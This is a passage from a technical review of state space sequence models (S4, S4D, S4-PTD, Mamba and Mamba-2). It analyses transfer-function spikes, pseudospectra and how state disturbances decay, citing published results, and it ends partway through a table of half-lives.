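At $s = i\omega$, each factor of the product has absolute value 1, so $|\varphi| = \omega/\sqrt{\omega^2+N^2}$. At frequencies far below $N$ this is small, and the two models nearly agree. At higher frequencies $|\varphi|$ approaches 1 while its phase keeps changing. Whenever $\varphi$ comes close to $-1$, the denominator is nearly zero and S4D's response rises sharply.

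The formula also explains a number that Gu and colleagues had found only by computation, the largest frequency $N^2/\pi$ among S4D-LegS's eigenvalues. These eigenvalues are the solutions of $1+\varphi(\lambda)=0$. Substituting $\lambda = -\tfrac12 + i\omega$ gives

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\arctan\frac{j+\tfrac12}{\omega} = \left(k-\tfrac12\right)\pi, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots$$

The largest solution has $k=1$. There $\omega$ is much larger than $N$, the sum is close to $N^2/(2\omega)$, and so $\omega \approx N^2/\pi$.

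For $N = 32$ this puts the last spike at 325.4. If the readout is the first Legendre coefficient, S4 passes 0.3% of a sine wave's amplitude at that frequency and S4D passes 64%, about 200 times as much. As $N$ grows, the spike moves out in proportion to $N^2$, but its height stays close to $2/\pi$. (These figures are calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues prove that the last spike lies at a frequency of order $N^2$ and that its height does not vanish.)

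### Agreement on each input, but not on all of them

Theorem 1 shows that the difference between the two models' outputs shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for a fixed input with finite energy that meets a mild smoothness condition. The input's frequency content must fall off at least as fast as $|\omega|^{-q}$ for some $q > \tfrac12$. This sharpens Gu and colleagues' convergence theorem, which gave no rate.

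Theorem 2 shows that the difference between the transfer functions does not shrink to zero uniformly over all frequencies. For every state size $N$, there is some input on which the two models disagree, and the disagreement does not fade as $N$ grows if the input's frequency moves with the last spike. Designers have to fix $N$ before seeing the data, and Theorem 1 gives them no guarantee for that $N$.

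Simulations with a step size of 0.001 agree with both theorems. For the input $e^{-t}$, the gap between the outputs fell as $1/N$. For a single pulse, which contains all frequencies equally and so violates the smoothness condition, the gap stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 as $N$ went from 5 to 100. Gu and colleagues' plots of the same pulse response look different because they fixed the step size in advance, and a coarse step hides the highest frequencies.

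Yu and colleagues also fed cosine waves into both systems at $N = 32$. At frequencies of 200 and 500, the outputs were of similar size, below 0.01. At 322.5, the diagonal system's output climbed to nearly 0.2 within 1,000 steps. This is a resonance and levels off, although the paper describes it as blowing up. A mode builds up at the same rate as it decays, and with a decay rate of ½ it reaches only 39% of its final amplitude after 1,000 steps. The small shift from 325.4 to 322.5 is expected from the bilinear rule, which moves a resonance at $\omega$ to $\tfrac{2}{\Delta}\arctan\tfrac{\omega\Delta}{2}$, or 322.6 here.

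### Sine waves and noisy photographs

In a synthetic task, Yu and colleagues trained S4 and S4D, each with 32 state entries per system, to predict the amplitude $a$, between 0 and 1, and the frequency from samples of $a\sin(\omega t)$. They trained on frequencies from 0 to 80 and tested up to 100. S4D did slightly better than S4 on frequencies in the training range. Above 80, S4D's predicted amplitude fell as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1, reaching values below −4. S4 extrapolated much better, and it also did better when the training data left out the frequencies between 40 and 60.

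The paper attributes the failure to a spike near 83. For $N = 32$, however, the untrained matrix has spikes at about 63 and 107 and none in between, so training or discretization presumably moved one of them. The explanation is plausible but less direct than the paper suggests.

The second experiment used sCIFAR, in which photographs are read pixel by pixel. The networks had four layers and 128 channels, with $A$ frozen at its starting value. Yu and colleagues trained on clean images and then added 10% sinusoidal noise to the test images at a frequency of 325.4, which made S4D's accuracy collapse. When they varied the noise frequency, accuracy fell below 30% at the spikes but dropped much less between them. This match is the paper's best evidence that the spikes cause the loss of accuracy.

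Freezing $A$ might have exaggerated the problem. In a further run, Yu and colleagues trained $A$ as usual and tracked the transfer functions as accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. The spikes became a little lower and moved slightly, but none disappeared. They conclude that training does not remove the weakness, though for this run they report the shape of the transfer function and not the accuracy on noisy images.

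They also say that this noise is a worst case, chosen to make S4D fail. The sensitive frequencies become sparser as the state grows. In a rough calculation, $N/2$ spikes, each about one unit wide, are spread over a range of $N^2/\pi$, so they cover about 5% of the range for $N = 32$ and 2.5% for $N = 64$. Noise spread evenly over all frequencies would mostly miss them, but a steady hum, such as mains interference in a recording, could happen to hit one.

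### Noise in the input and disturbances in the state

These failures do not by themselves mean that disturbances last longer in S4D. Input noise enters at every step, always along $B$, and its effects add up, while a disturbance in the sense used here enters once and can point in any direction. In S4D-LegS, noise at a spike leaves a larger trace than noise elsewhere, but both traces take the same number of steps to halve once the noise stops, because all modes fade at the same rate.

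The width of a spike in $G$ measures how persistent a mode is, because it equals twice the mode's decay rate. The spike's height also depends on $B$ and $C$. A mode that $B$ does not excite or $C$ does not pass to the output produces no spike, so a smooth transfer function does not prove that disturbances fade quickly.

Control theorists keep the two kinds of error apart by giving each its own term. Lienen, Saydemir and Günnemann (2025), in *UnHiPPO*, apply their standard model to HiPPO:

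$$dx = (\Phi x + \Gamma u)\,dt + d\beta, \qquad y_k = \Psi x_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $d\beta$ is noise in the state and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise in the measurements. HiPPO has neither term and treats the data as the control signal $u$. This theory assumes $u$ is exact, so every error in the data enters the state at full strength.

UnHiPPO instead treats each data point as a noisy measurement of the reconstruction $B^\top x$. It first extrapolates the stored history with a damped version of the unstable matrix $U$ from the section on the sign of the low-rank term. It then corrects the state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against a noisy measurement. The correction has the same form as HiPPO's, but a gain vector $K$ replaces $B$, so the model adopts only part of each new value. This initialization made the LSSL more resistant to noise in its input data,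 but that result does not cover edits a researcher makes to the state.

### Perturb, then diagonalize

S4D avoids HiPPO's numerically useless eigenvectors by diagonalizing a different matrix. Yu and colleagues stay closer to the original. They add a small matrix $E$ and diagonalize the sum:

$$A + E = \tilde V\tilde\Lambda\tilde V^{-1}$$

The new model, S4-PTD, starts from the diagonal matrix $\tilde\Lambda$ and the input vector $\tilde V^{-1}B$. S5-PTD does the same for S5.

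The entries of $\tilde\Lambda$ can be far from the exact eigenvalues $-1, -2, \dots, -N$, so the forward error can be large. The backward error is small because the entries are the exact eigenvalues of a nearby matrix. Yu and colleagues argue that only the backward error matters here, since the model needs HiPPO's input-output behavior but not its exact eigenvalues.

Their Theorem 3 bounds the damage. If $E$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$, and $B$ and $C$ have length 1 in the original coordinates, then at every frequency the transfer function changes by at most

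$$(2\ln N + 4)\,\varepsilon$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. The bound grows only logarithmically with the state size and covers all frequencies at once, which is the uniform guarantee that S4D lacks.

A smaller $E$ keeps the model closer to HiPPO but makes the eigenvectors overlap more. The condition number $\kappa = \|\tilde V\|\,\|\tilde V^{-1}\|$ measures the overlap. It is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors of equal length and grows as they become more nearly parallel. Yu and colleagues choose $E$ by minimizing $\kappa + \gamma\|E\|$, where the constant $\gamma$ sets the balance. These are their results for $N = 64$, with the third column calculated from the norm of the HiPPO matrix, about 2,600:

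| $\gamma$ | Norm of $E$ | Share of HiPPO's norm | Condition number $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10$ | 38.9 | 1.5% | 15 |
| $10^3$ | 7.3 | 0.28% | 65 |
| $10^5$ | 1.4 | 0.05% | 280 |
| $10^7$ | 0.27 | 0.01% | 1,220 |

Even the last value is tiny next to the numbers of size $10^{24}$ in HiPPO's own eigenvectors.

In the sCIFAR experiment, S4-PTD stayed accurate at all the noise frequencies. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its closeness to S4, but the bound in Theorem 3 is too loose to support that explanation. They used an $E$ whose norm was about 10% of HiPPO's, or about 65 for $N = 32$. The bound then allows a change of more than 700, although the normalized transfer function never exceeds 3.3. Actual errors are evidently far smaller than the bound. In simulations with random $E$ of norm 0.1, the average error fell roughly as $1/N^2$. The robustness of S4-PTD is therefore an experimental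 finding. The noise test did not include S4, so its robustness to the same noise is inferred from its smooth transfer function.

On the Long Range Arena, the perturbed models did at least as well as the diagonal ones:

| Model | Average | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 86.09 | 96.35 |
| S4D | 84.89 | 91.95 |
| S4-PTD | 86.58 | 96.39 |
| S5 | 87.46 | 98.58 |
| S5-PTD | 87.61 | 98.52 |

S4-PTD regains the four points that S4D lost on Path-X. Yu and colleagues also changed some training settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, so the starting matrix may not account for all of the gain. The difference between S5 and S5-PTD is too small to mean much.

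### Pseudospectra

S4-PTD works because matrices with very different eigenvalues can describe almost the same system. This is convenient for building models, but it also means that the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix can be an unreliable guide to how long disturbances last.

The pseudospectrum makes the warning precise. For a number $\varepsilon > 0$, the $\varepsilon$-pseudospectrum of $A$ is the set of all complex numbers that become eigenvalues after some change to $A$ of norm less than $\varepsilon$. Embree (2017), in *Pseudospectra*, proves that two other definitions give the same set:

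$$\|Av - zv\| < \varepsilon \;\text{ for some } v \text{ of length 1}, \qquad \|(zI-A)^{-1}\| > \frac1\varepsilon$$

The first of these is the useful one for disturbances. The vector $v$ is almost an eigenvector, and it behaves like one with eigenvalue $z$ for a while. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the longer this lasts. The University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* explains that if the matrix is normal, the set consists of discs of radius $\varepsilon$ around the eigenvalues. A small change to the matrix therefore moves the eigenvalues only a little. For non-normal matrices, the set can be much larger.

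HiPPO-LegS with $N = 64$ gives a concrete case, calculated here from the published matrix. Number the columns from 0 and add

$$0.00037\,(-1)^k\sqrt{2k+1}$$

to entry $k$ of the first row. The largest of these additions is 0.0042, in a matrix whose entries reach 126. The change has norm 0.024, less than a hundred-thousandth of the norm of $A$. Yet the slowest decay rate drops from 1 to 0.75, which raises the longest time constant from 100 to 133 steps at a step size of 0.01.

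Disturbances decay almost identically under the two matrices. Because HiPPO shrinks every disturbance at a rate of at least ½, one can show that the remainders under the two matrices never differ by more than 2% of the disturbance's starting length. The new slow eigenvector already decayed slowly under the original matrix, where between 45% and 49% of it remains after 100 steps, compared with the 37% one would expect based on that matrix's slowest eigenvalue.

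The two sets of eigenvalues imply different long-term behavior, and each eventually describes its own matrix correctly, but by then little of the disturbance is left. According to Embree, eigenvalues govern late times, the numerical range (the set of values $v^*Av$ for vectors $v$ of length 1) governs the first instant, and pseudospectra give some information about the time between.

The numerical range also limits how misleading HiPPO's eigenvalues can be. Every point in it has real part at most $-\tfrac12$, so after a change of norm $\varepsilon$ to the matrix, every decay rate is still at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. The distance to instability is therefore at least $\tfrac12$, where Kostić and colleagues define this distance as the size of the smallest change that brings an eigenvalue to the edge of the stable region. A trained S4 model with untied vectors has no such guarantee.

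*Neural-Guided Domain Restriction to Accelerate Pseudospectra Computation for Structured Non-normal Banded Matrices* (2026) gives an extreme example, a 32 × 32 matrix with ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All its eigenvalues are zero. As a transition matrix, it is a shift register that moves each state entry down one place at every step, so a disturbance to the first entry keeps its full size for 31 steps and vanishes at the 32nd. Changing the top right entry from zero to one millionth moves all 32 eigenvalues to absolute value 0.65, because $0.65^{32}$ is about $10^{-6}$. The original eigenvalues suggest immediate forgetting and the new ones suggest a time constant of 2.3 steps, but neither set describes how the disturbance persists at full size for 31 steps.

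Yu, Mahoney and Erichson (2024), in *HOPE for a Robust Parameterization of Long-memory State Space Models*, let training choose the first $n$ values of the convolution kernel freely and fixed the rest at zero. At the base step size, the equivalent recurrence is a shift register with all eigenvalues at zero. They trained the model on photographs followed by 1,024 steps of random noise, so it had to remember the image through the noise. After training, its response to a pulse did not decay over 64 units of time, while that of a trained S4D decayed exponentially. HOPE also classified the noise-padded images much more accurately than S4D.

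The same paper shows that diagonal models have the opposite sensitivity. A small shift in an eigenvalue with decay rate $a$ can change the transfer function in proportion to $1/a^2$. For a decay rate of 0.01 this factor is 10,000, and for ½ it is 4. The eigenvalues of the slow modes therefore have to be accurate in a diagonal model, whereas in S4 a visible shift in the slowest eigenvalue may mean almost nothing.

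### How far the eigenvalues can be off

The condition number gives a simple limit. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) states it for any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors:

$$\|\bar A^k\delta\| \le \kappa\,\rho^k\,\|\delta\|$$

where $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The factor $\kappa$ can delay the visible decay by up to $\ln\kappa$ time constants. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.99$, that is about 700 steps during which a disturbance may not shrink at all, with no sign of it in the eigenvalues.

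The limit is informative for S4-PTD. Its stored matrix is diagonal, so disturbances to the stored state decay at exactly the rates given by the entries of $\tilde\Lambda$. For a disturbance measured in HiPPO's coordinates, the delay is at most 2.7 time constants when $\kappa = 15$ and 7.1 when $\kappa = 1{,}220$. For HiPPO, $\kappa$ is so large that the formula permits enormous growth, although no disturbance grows. A large condition number therefore means only that the eigenvalues are not enough to determine how disturbances evolve.

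*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) assumes that the transition matrices share one fixed set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Under this assumption, eigenvalues are a reliable measure of memory. Diagonal models satisfy the assumption in their stored coordinates, even when their eigenvalues change from token to token.

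## Mamba: decay rates that depend on the input

S4 and its diagonal successors multiply the state by the same transition matrix at every step, so the rates at which a disturbance decays are fixed once training ends. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, December 2023) lets each token speed up or slow down the decay. The paper's largest language model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 63.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size.

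Selective copying, a toy task, shows why fixed decay rates are a limitation. A model has to reproduce marked tokens placed at random positions among filler tokens, but a fixed matrix preserves the filler just as well as the marked tokens. In otherwise identical networks, S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy, while Gu and Dao's selective layers reached 97.0%.

### The selective recurrence

Mamba runs a separate system for each channel, typically with 16 state entries, and keeps $A$ diagonal. The diagonal entries $a_n$ are real. Mamba stores each one as minus the exponential of a trained number, so they always stay negative. With $t$ now counting tokens, one channel computes

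$$x_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,x_{t-1} + \bar B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t x_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \operatorname{softplus}(z_t) = \ln(1+e^{z_t})$$

Here $z_t$ is a trained constant plus a linear function of the layer's input at token $t$, and $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of the same input. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) explains that this input is the output of a short convolution, which mixes in a few preceding tokens. It also notes that Mamba uses $\bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$ instead of the exact zero-order-hold formula. None of these quantities depends on the state.

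The softplus function makes any number positive. When $z_t$ is well below zero, $\Delta_t$ is close to $e^{z_t}$, so lowering $z_t$ by 1 slows the decay by a factor of 2.7. When $z_t$ is well above zero, $\Delta_t$ is close to $z_t$. The trained constants start at values that put $\Delta_t$ between 0.001 and 0.1, the same range as in S4, which corresponds to $z_t$ between about −6.9 and −2.3.

Gu and Dao relate $\Delta_t$ to the gates of older recurrent networks. For a single state with $a = -1$ and $B = 1$, the exact zero-order hold gives

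$$x_t = (1-g_t)\,x_{t-1} + g_t u_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

because $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^{z_t}) = 1-g_t$. A large step size replaces the old state with the current input, and a small one keeps the state and ignores the input.

The step size is therefore no longer a physical length of time. *TIDES* (2026) treats this as a drawback for irregularly sampled data, since Mamba can use the real time between samples only if it is supplied as an extra input. TIDES reserves $\Delta$ for elapsed time and makes the entries of $A$ depend on the input instead. The decay of a disturbance depends only on the product $\Delta_t A$, and Gu and Dao expected a selective $A$ to work about as well as a selective $\Delta$.

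Mamba's transition changes at every token, so there is no single convolution kernel to compute. Mamba instead trains by running the recurrence with a parallel scan, as S5 did. Training this way would expose an unstable matrix, which SaShiMi's training did not, although the negative $a_n$ already rule one out.

### Starting from a spectrum that had done badly

Mamba's default starting values are $a_n = -(n+1)$, with $n$ counted from 0. These are the eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrix, used without its eigenvectors. This initialization, called S4D-Real, scored 5 to 10 points below S4D-Inv when Gu and colleagues tested it on photographs and speech. Gu and Dao compared four choices of starting values in language models of about 350 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

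| Starting values | Type | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| $-\tfrac12 + ni$ | complex | 9.16 |
| $-\tfrac12$ for every state | real | 8.85 |
| $-(n+1)$ | real | 8.71 |
| random sizes, log-normal | real | 8.71 |

The real spectrum, which failed on photographs and speech, tied for best on text. Selection alone does not explain the difference. When Gu and Dao put non-selective layers into the same architecture, the real version performed almost as well as the complex one, with perplexities of 10.56 and 10.54. The kind of data probably matters more. Gu and Dao suggest that complex values help with continuous signals, and they switched to them for their long-audio experiment. Mamba-3 later reintroduced oscillation for language too.

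Having many different decay rates also seems to matter less than expected. Starting all states at $-\tfrac12$ raised perplexity by only 0.14, although training could then spread the rates out. In another experiment, increasing the number of states per channel from 1 to 16 improved perplexity from 9.88 to 9.81 with constant $B$ and $C$, and from 9.73 to 8.71 with input-dependent $B$ and $C$. When $B$ and $C$ are constant, the extra states add little besides more decay rates. When they depend on the input, the extra states also let the model store different information separately, which apparently accounts for most of the benefit.

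### How much of a disturbance survives

Add a vector $\delta_s$ to one channel's state at token $s$, and keep the layer's inputs the same as in the undisturbed run. Since $\Delta_t$ depends on those inputs and not on the state, both runs have the same step sizes. The terms $\bar B_t u_t$ cancel in the difference, and each entry is multiplied by $e^{a_n\Delta_t}$ at every token. At token $t$, entry $n$ of the disturbance is

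$$\delta_{n,t} = \exp\!\left(-|a_n|\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\right)\delta_{n,s}$$

This is exact within one layer for a disturbance of any size. In an LSTM, by contrast, the gates depend on the network's previous output, so a disturbance can change its own rate of decay.

Decay depends on the sum of the step sizes rather than the number of steps. At a constant $\Delta = 0.01$, the state with $a=-1$ has a time constant of 100 tokens, and the state with $a=-16$ has a time constant of about 6 tokens. The values in the table are calculated from the formula, using Mamba's starting decay rates and illustrative step sizes, and were not measured on a trained model.

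| What follows the disturbance | Sum of $\Delta$ | Left at $a=-1$ | Left at $a=-4$ | Left at $a=-16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens with $\Delta=0.01$ | 0.1 | 90.5% | 67.0% | 20.2% |
| 100 tokens with $\Delta=0.01$ | 1 | 36.8% | 1.8% | 0.00001% |
| 100 tokens with $\Delta=0.0001$ | 0.01 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 85.2% |
| 1 token with $\Delta=5$ | 5 | 0.7% | $2\times10^{-7}$% | $2\times10^{-33}$% |

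A single token with $\Delta = 5$ thus erases more of the disturbance than 100 ordinary tokens do. The amount left at the end depends only on the sum of the $\Delta$ values, so it is the same wherever this token appears after the edit. The token's position does strongly affect how much of the disturbance remains at intermediate steps. The token has no effect on a disturbance caused by an edit just after it.

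All 16 states of a channel share one $\Delta_t$. At the starting values, if the slowest state retains a fraction $r$ of a disturbance, the state with $a=-16$ retains $r^{16}$. A token can slow or speed up the whole channel, but it cannot clear one state without also clearing every state that decays at least as fast. Huang and colleagues built a variant, Mamba-$\Delta^\top$, in which the step size differs between state entries and is the same for all channels. They tested it on a task where the model must report what followed the latest earlier occurrence of the current token, which requires replacing one stored item while keeping the others. The variant did at least as well as Mamba at every size they tried.

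Changing an input is not quite the same as disturbing the state. The derivative that Huang and colleagues compute has two parts. One is the change in what the token writes. The other comes from the token's own $\Delta$, which changes how much of the earlier state survives that step. Both parts then fade by the factor above, apart from the few following tokens whose step sizes also shift because of the short convolution. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) arranges the written part as a weight of token $s$ on the output at token $t$:

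$$C_t\,\exp\!\left(A\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\right)\Delta_s B_s$$

Researchers can use these weights somewhat like a transformer's attention map. However, the weights are calculated for fixed step sizes, so they do not show how the output would change if a token altered those step sizes.

### Why the diagonal form matters when transitions vary

With a fixed transition matrix, eigenvalues inside the unit circle guarantee that every disturbance eventually dies out. With matrices that change from step to step, they do not. Consider two matrices that take turns:

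$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of $M_1$ and $M_2$ are zero, so applying either matrix twice erases any disturbance. But when the two alternate, they multiply the disturbance $(0,1)$ by 4 every two steps, because each matrix moves the disturbance into the coordinate that the other one amplifies.

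Mamba's state matrices are all diagonal in the same coordinates, so a disturbance to one state entry stays in that entry. At each token the model multiplies each entry of the disturbance by a number between 0 and 1, so the entries keep their signs and the disturbance's length shrinks whatever its direction. The temporary growth that non-normal matrices can produce therefore cannot occur in the state, whatever text the model reads.

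A disturbance spread over several entries changes direction because some entries decay faster than others. If it starts out equal in all 16 entries, then at $\Delta = 0.01$ it retains 52% of its length after 10 tokens and 10% after 100. After 100 tokens, almost all of what remains is in the slowest-decaying entry.

### One decay factor per head in Mamba-2

Dao and Gu (2024) simplified the transition further in *Transformers are SSMs*. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and multiplies each head's whole state by a single number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. The matrix $A$ for each head is then a negative scalar times the identity.

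Dao and Gu describe this as giving up a little expressive power for much faster training. Their algorithm, which relies on the matrix multiplication units of modern chips, runs 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan and allows states at least eight times as large. It computes a layer's outputs as in attention but without the softmax, and multiplies the weights by a mask with entries

$$L_{ts} = \alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{s+1} = \exp\!\left(-|a|\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\right)$$

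This is the survival factor of a disturbance, so in Mamba-2 it appears directly as part of the computation.

Within a Mamba-2 head, every disturbance decays at the same rate and keeps its direction. If a head has 64 channels with 128 state entries each, 8,192 numbers share one decay factor per token. In Mamba, by contrast, a channel with a moderately large $\Delta_t$ loses its fast-decaying entries but keeps much of its slow-decaying ones. Someone who wants an edit to last in Mamba-2 therefore has to choose the right head, since the edit's direction within a head doesn't affect how long it lasts.

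### Holding information and clearing it

Lemma 2 of Huang and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for a model to retain information for thousands of tokens. If $|a_n|$ times the sum of the step sizes never exceeds a constant $c$, then at least a fraction $e^{-c}$ of the state's sensitivity to an early input survives, however long the sequence gets. To meet this condition over a long sequence, the model has to keep $\Delta_t$ close to zero almost all the time, which Huang and colleagues call freezing time.

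One test of this required the model to remember the fifth token of a random sequence of 50. The networks had about 9,000 parameters and no convolution or gating. When the input included each token's position, Mamba scored 100% and S4D scored 8%. Mamba's per-token decay factors were mostly near 0 before the fifth token and mostly near 1 from then on, so it cleared the state, stored the token and then held it.

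Without positions, Mamba also scored 8%. A random token contains no information about its position, so the layer cannot identify the fifth token and determine when to start holding its state. Holding the state therefore requires both a formula that permits a small step size and an input at each token with enough information to choose the right one.

Researchers disagree about how much models rely on a changing step size, $\Delta$. Gu and Dao trained separate models with different parameters made input-dependent, and concluded that $\Delta$ is the most important. Perplexity was 10.93 with no input-dependent parameters, 9.81 with only $\Delta$, 9.98 with only $C$, 10.15 with only $B$, and 8.71 with all three.

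*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by freezing parts of trained models. In MambaVision-T, a vision model that combines Mamba layers with attention, freezing all three parts in one Mamba layer lowered performance by at most 0.23 percentage points. Freezing them in every Mamba layer did between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling those layers, mainly through $B$ and $C$. The same split appeared in the language model mamba-130m on repeated random token sequences.

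The two results are compatible. A model in which only $\Delta$ is selective must use it for all filtering, while one that also has a selective $B$ and $C$ can leave much of the filtering to them. $B_t$ affects only what enters the state and $C_t$ only what is read from it, so neither changes how fast a disturbance decays within the state. If trained models select mainly through these two, one time constant per channel may describe their decay fairly well. A vision model and one small language model on an artificial task are weak evidence that this holds for language models in general.

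### What a non-positive Lyapunov exponent rules out

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, asked whether small errors could snowball inside Mamba. They wanted to know whether people can safely fine-tune it in reduced numerical precision, which they also tested on trained models. Their tool is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate per step at which two nearly identical runs separate:

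$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\ln\left\|\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_{t-1}}\right\|$$

A positive exponent means that tiny differences grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system. For a fixed transition matrix, the exponent is $\ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. The exponent therefore extends the slowest eigenvalue to transitions that change.

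Their Theorem 1 states that small differences never grow exponentially within a Mamba or Mamba-2 block, and the proof shows that the exponent is zero or negative. The proof is short because everything is diagonal. Each derivative is $e^{\Delta_t A}$, the product adds up the step sizes, and the exponent comes out as

$$\lambda_{\max} = -|a_i|\,\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the long-run average step size and $i$ is the entry that decays most slowly.

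The formula is more useful than the theorem. With $|a_i| = 1$, an average step size of 0.1 gives an exponent of −0.1 and a time constant of 10 tokens, while an average step size of 0.0001 gives an exponent of −0.0001 and a time constant of 10,000 tokens. The theorem holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

A Lyapunov exponent of at most zero does not guarantee that a disturbance fades. Halloran and colleagues write that nearby runs converge under this condition, and a restatement in their appendix describes the differences as exponentially decreasing. Neither conclusion follows when the exponent is exactly zero. If $\Delta_t$ shrinks fast enough to meet Huang and colleagues' condition, the long-run average step size is zero, so the exponent is zero, but part of the disturbance stays forever. Rounding also adds a new error at every token. With a time constant of 10,000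 tokens, equal errors could add up to about 10,000 times a single error without any exponential growth.

Even the exact exponent can mislead over a limited stretch of text. Suppose each 1,000-token document has $\Delta = 0.001$ throughout, except for a reset with $\Delta = 5$ at the last token. The average step size is 0.006. At that average, the state with $a = -1$ would retain 5% of a disturbance from the start of a document after 500 tokens. It actually retains 61%, because nearly all the decay happens at the reset.

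The theorem also covers only one block with given inputs. In a stack, a disturbance in one layer changes the inputs of the layers above, which changes their step sizes. Suppose an upper channel has $a=-1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, and a disturbance below raises its $z_t$ by 0.1 for 100 tokens. The step size rises to about 0.011, and the channel keeps 33.1% of an earlier memory instead of 36.8%, a loss of a tenth. If the lower disturbance then vanishes, the loss persists and fades at the upper channel's own rate, which may be much slower.

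### How close to zero the step size must stay

Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, gives a bound that does depend on how long the influence has to last. Sessa is a rival design that puts attention inside a recurrent loop, and the paper compares how influence fades in it, in transformers and in Mamba. For one Mamba block, with $\lambda$ the slowest decay rate in $A$, Proposition 4 states

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial u_s}\right\| \le K\exp\!\left(-\lambda\sum_{r=s+1}^{t}\Delta_r\right)$$

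The constant $K$ depends on the sizes of the inputs and weights. Unlike the attention-like weights, this derivative includes the effect of an input on its own step size. Horbatko assumes that each token's parameters depend on that token alone, which leaves out the short convolution.

The next step is to suppose that the model cannot freeze time, so that the step sizes over every relevant interval add up to at least $c$ times its length. Substituting this into the bound gives

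$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial u_s}\right\| \le K e^{-\lambda c\,(t-s)}$$

Influence then decays exponentially with distance. The mathematics here is a single substitution, and the interesting question is whether real models meet the condition.

Mamba normalizes the values that enter each block, so $z_t$ stays within some range and the step size, which is the softplus of $z_t$, always stays above some positive $c$. Huang and colleagues' condition for permanent memory therefore cannot hold on an endless text. But $c$ may be tiny. The table shows how small the average step size must be for half of a disturbance to survive, again calculated from the formula.

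| Tokens to survive | Average $\Delta$ for $a=-1$ | Steady $z_t$ needed | Average $\Delta$ for $a=-16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0069 | −5.0 | 0.00043 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | −7.3 | 0.000043 |
| 10,000 | 0.000069 | −9.6 | 0.0000043 |

Each tenfold increase in duration requires $z_t$ to be only 2.3 lower, so the layer can reach the necessary values, but keeping $z_t$ that low at every token is harder. If a single token in the 10,000 has $\Delta = 5$, less than 1% of the disturbance remains, regardless of $\Delta$ at the other tokens. Horbatko suggests that the layer fails to keep $z_t$ low when its inputs for relevant and irrelevant tokens are similar, which is also why Mamba failed the fifth-token task without positions.

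For comparison, Horbatko shows that influence in a transformer whose attention spreads evenly falls off like $1/\ell$ with distance $\ell$, and that in Sessa it can fall off like $\ell^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Any such power law eventually exceeds a decaying exponential, but this can take many tokens. Leaving out constant factors, a power law with $\beta = \tfrac12$ leaves 1% of the influence after 10,000 tokens. A Mamba state with $a = -1$ and an average step size of 0.0001 keeps 37% over the same distance, and its influence remains larger until about 54,500 tokens.

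Horbatko also extends the bound to stacked layers, which Halloran and colleagues' theorem does not cover. If influence decays exponentially in each of $M$ layers and the slowest of their rates is $c_*$, the influence through the whole stack is at most a constant times

$$(1+\ell)^{M-1}e^{-c_*\ell}$$

The extra factor arises because influence can travel along the sequence in one layer before moving up to the next, and the number of such routes grows with distance. The exponential eventually dominates, but the bound is very loose for deep models. With 24 layers and $c_* = 0.01$, the expression stays above 1 until about 23,100 tokens, although a single layer with that rate has a time constant of 100 tokens. The bound also assumes that the input text is given, so it does not apply once the model's output is fed back as input.

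## Measurements of memory and disturbance in trained Mamba models

How fast a disturbance fades in a trained Mamba layer depends on the layer's decay rates and step sizes. The published weights contain the decay rates, but the model computes the step sizes only as it processes a text. Most published measurements cover either the decay rates or the step sizes, and few follow a disturbance through a running model.

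### Decay rates in Mamba-2

In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) mapped the decay rates of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, which has 48 layers. Each head has a single decay rate $|a|$, and each row of the map shows $e^{-|a|}$ for the heads of one layer, sorted from largest to smallest. Layers throughout the model have some values near 1 and others near 0. Lu and colleagues associate the high values with long-range context and the low ones with local context.

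The map leaves out the step size $\Delta$. A head multiplies its state by $e^{-|a|\Delta}$, which equals $e^{-|a|}$ only when $\Delta = 1$. The table gives half-lives in tokens, calculated rather than measured, from the mapped values and the range of step sizes that Mamba starts from.

| Value on the map | $\Delta = 0.001$ | $\Delta = 0.01$ | $\Delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68,968 | 6,897 | 690 |
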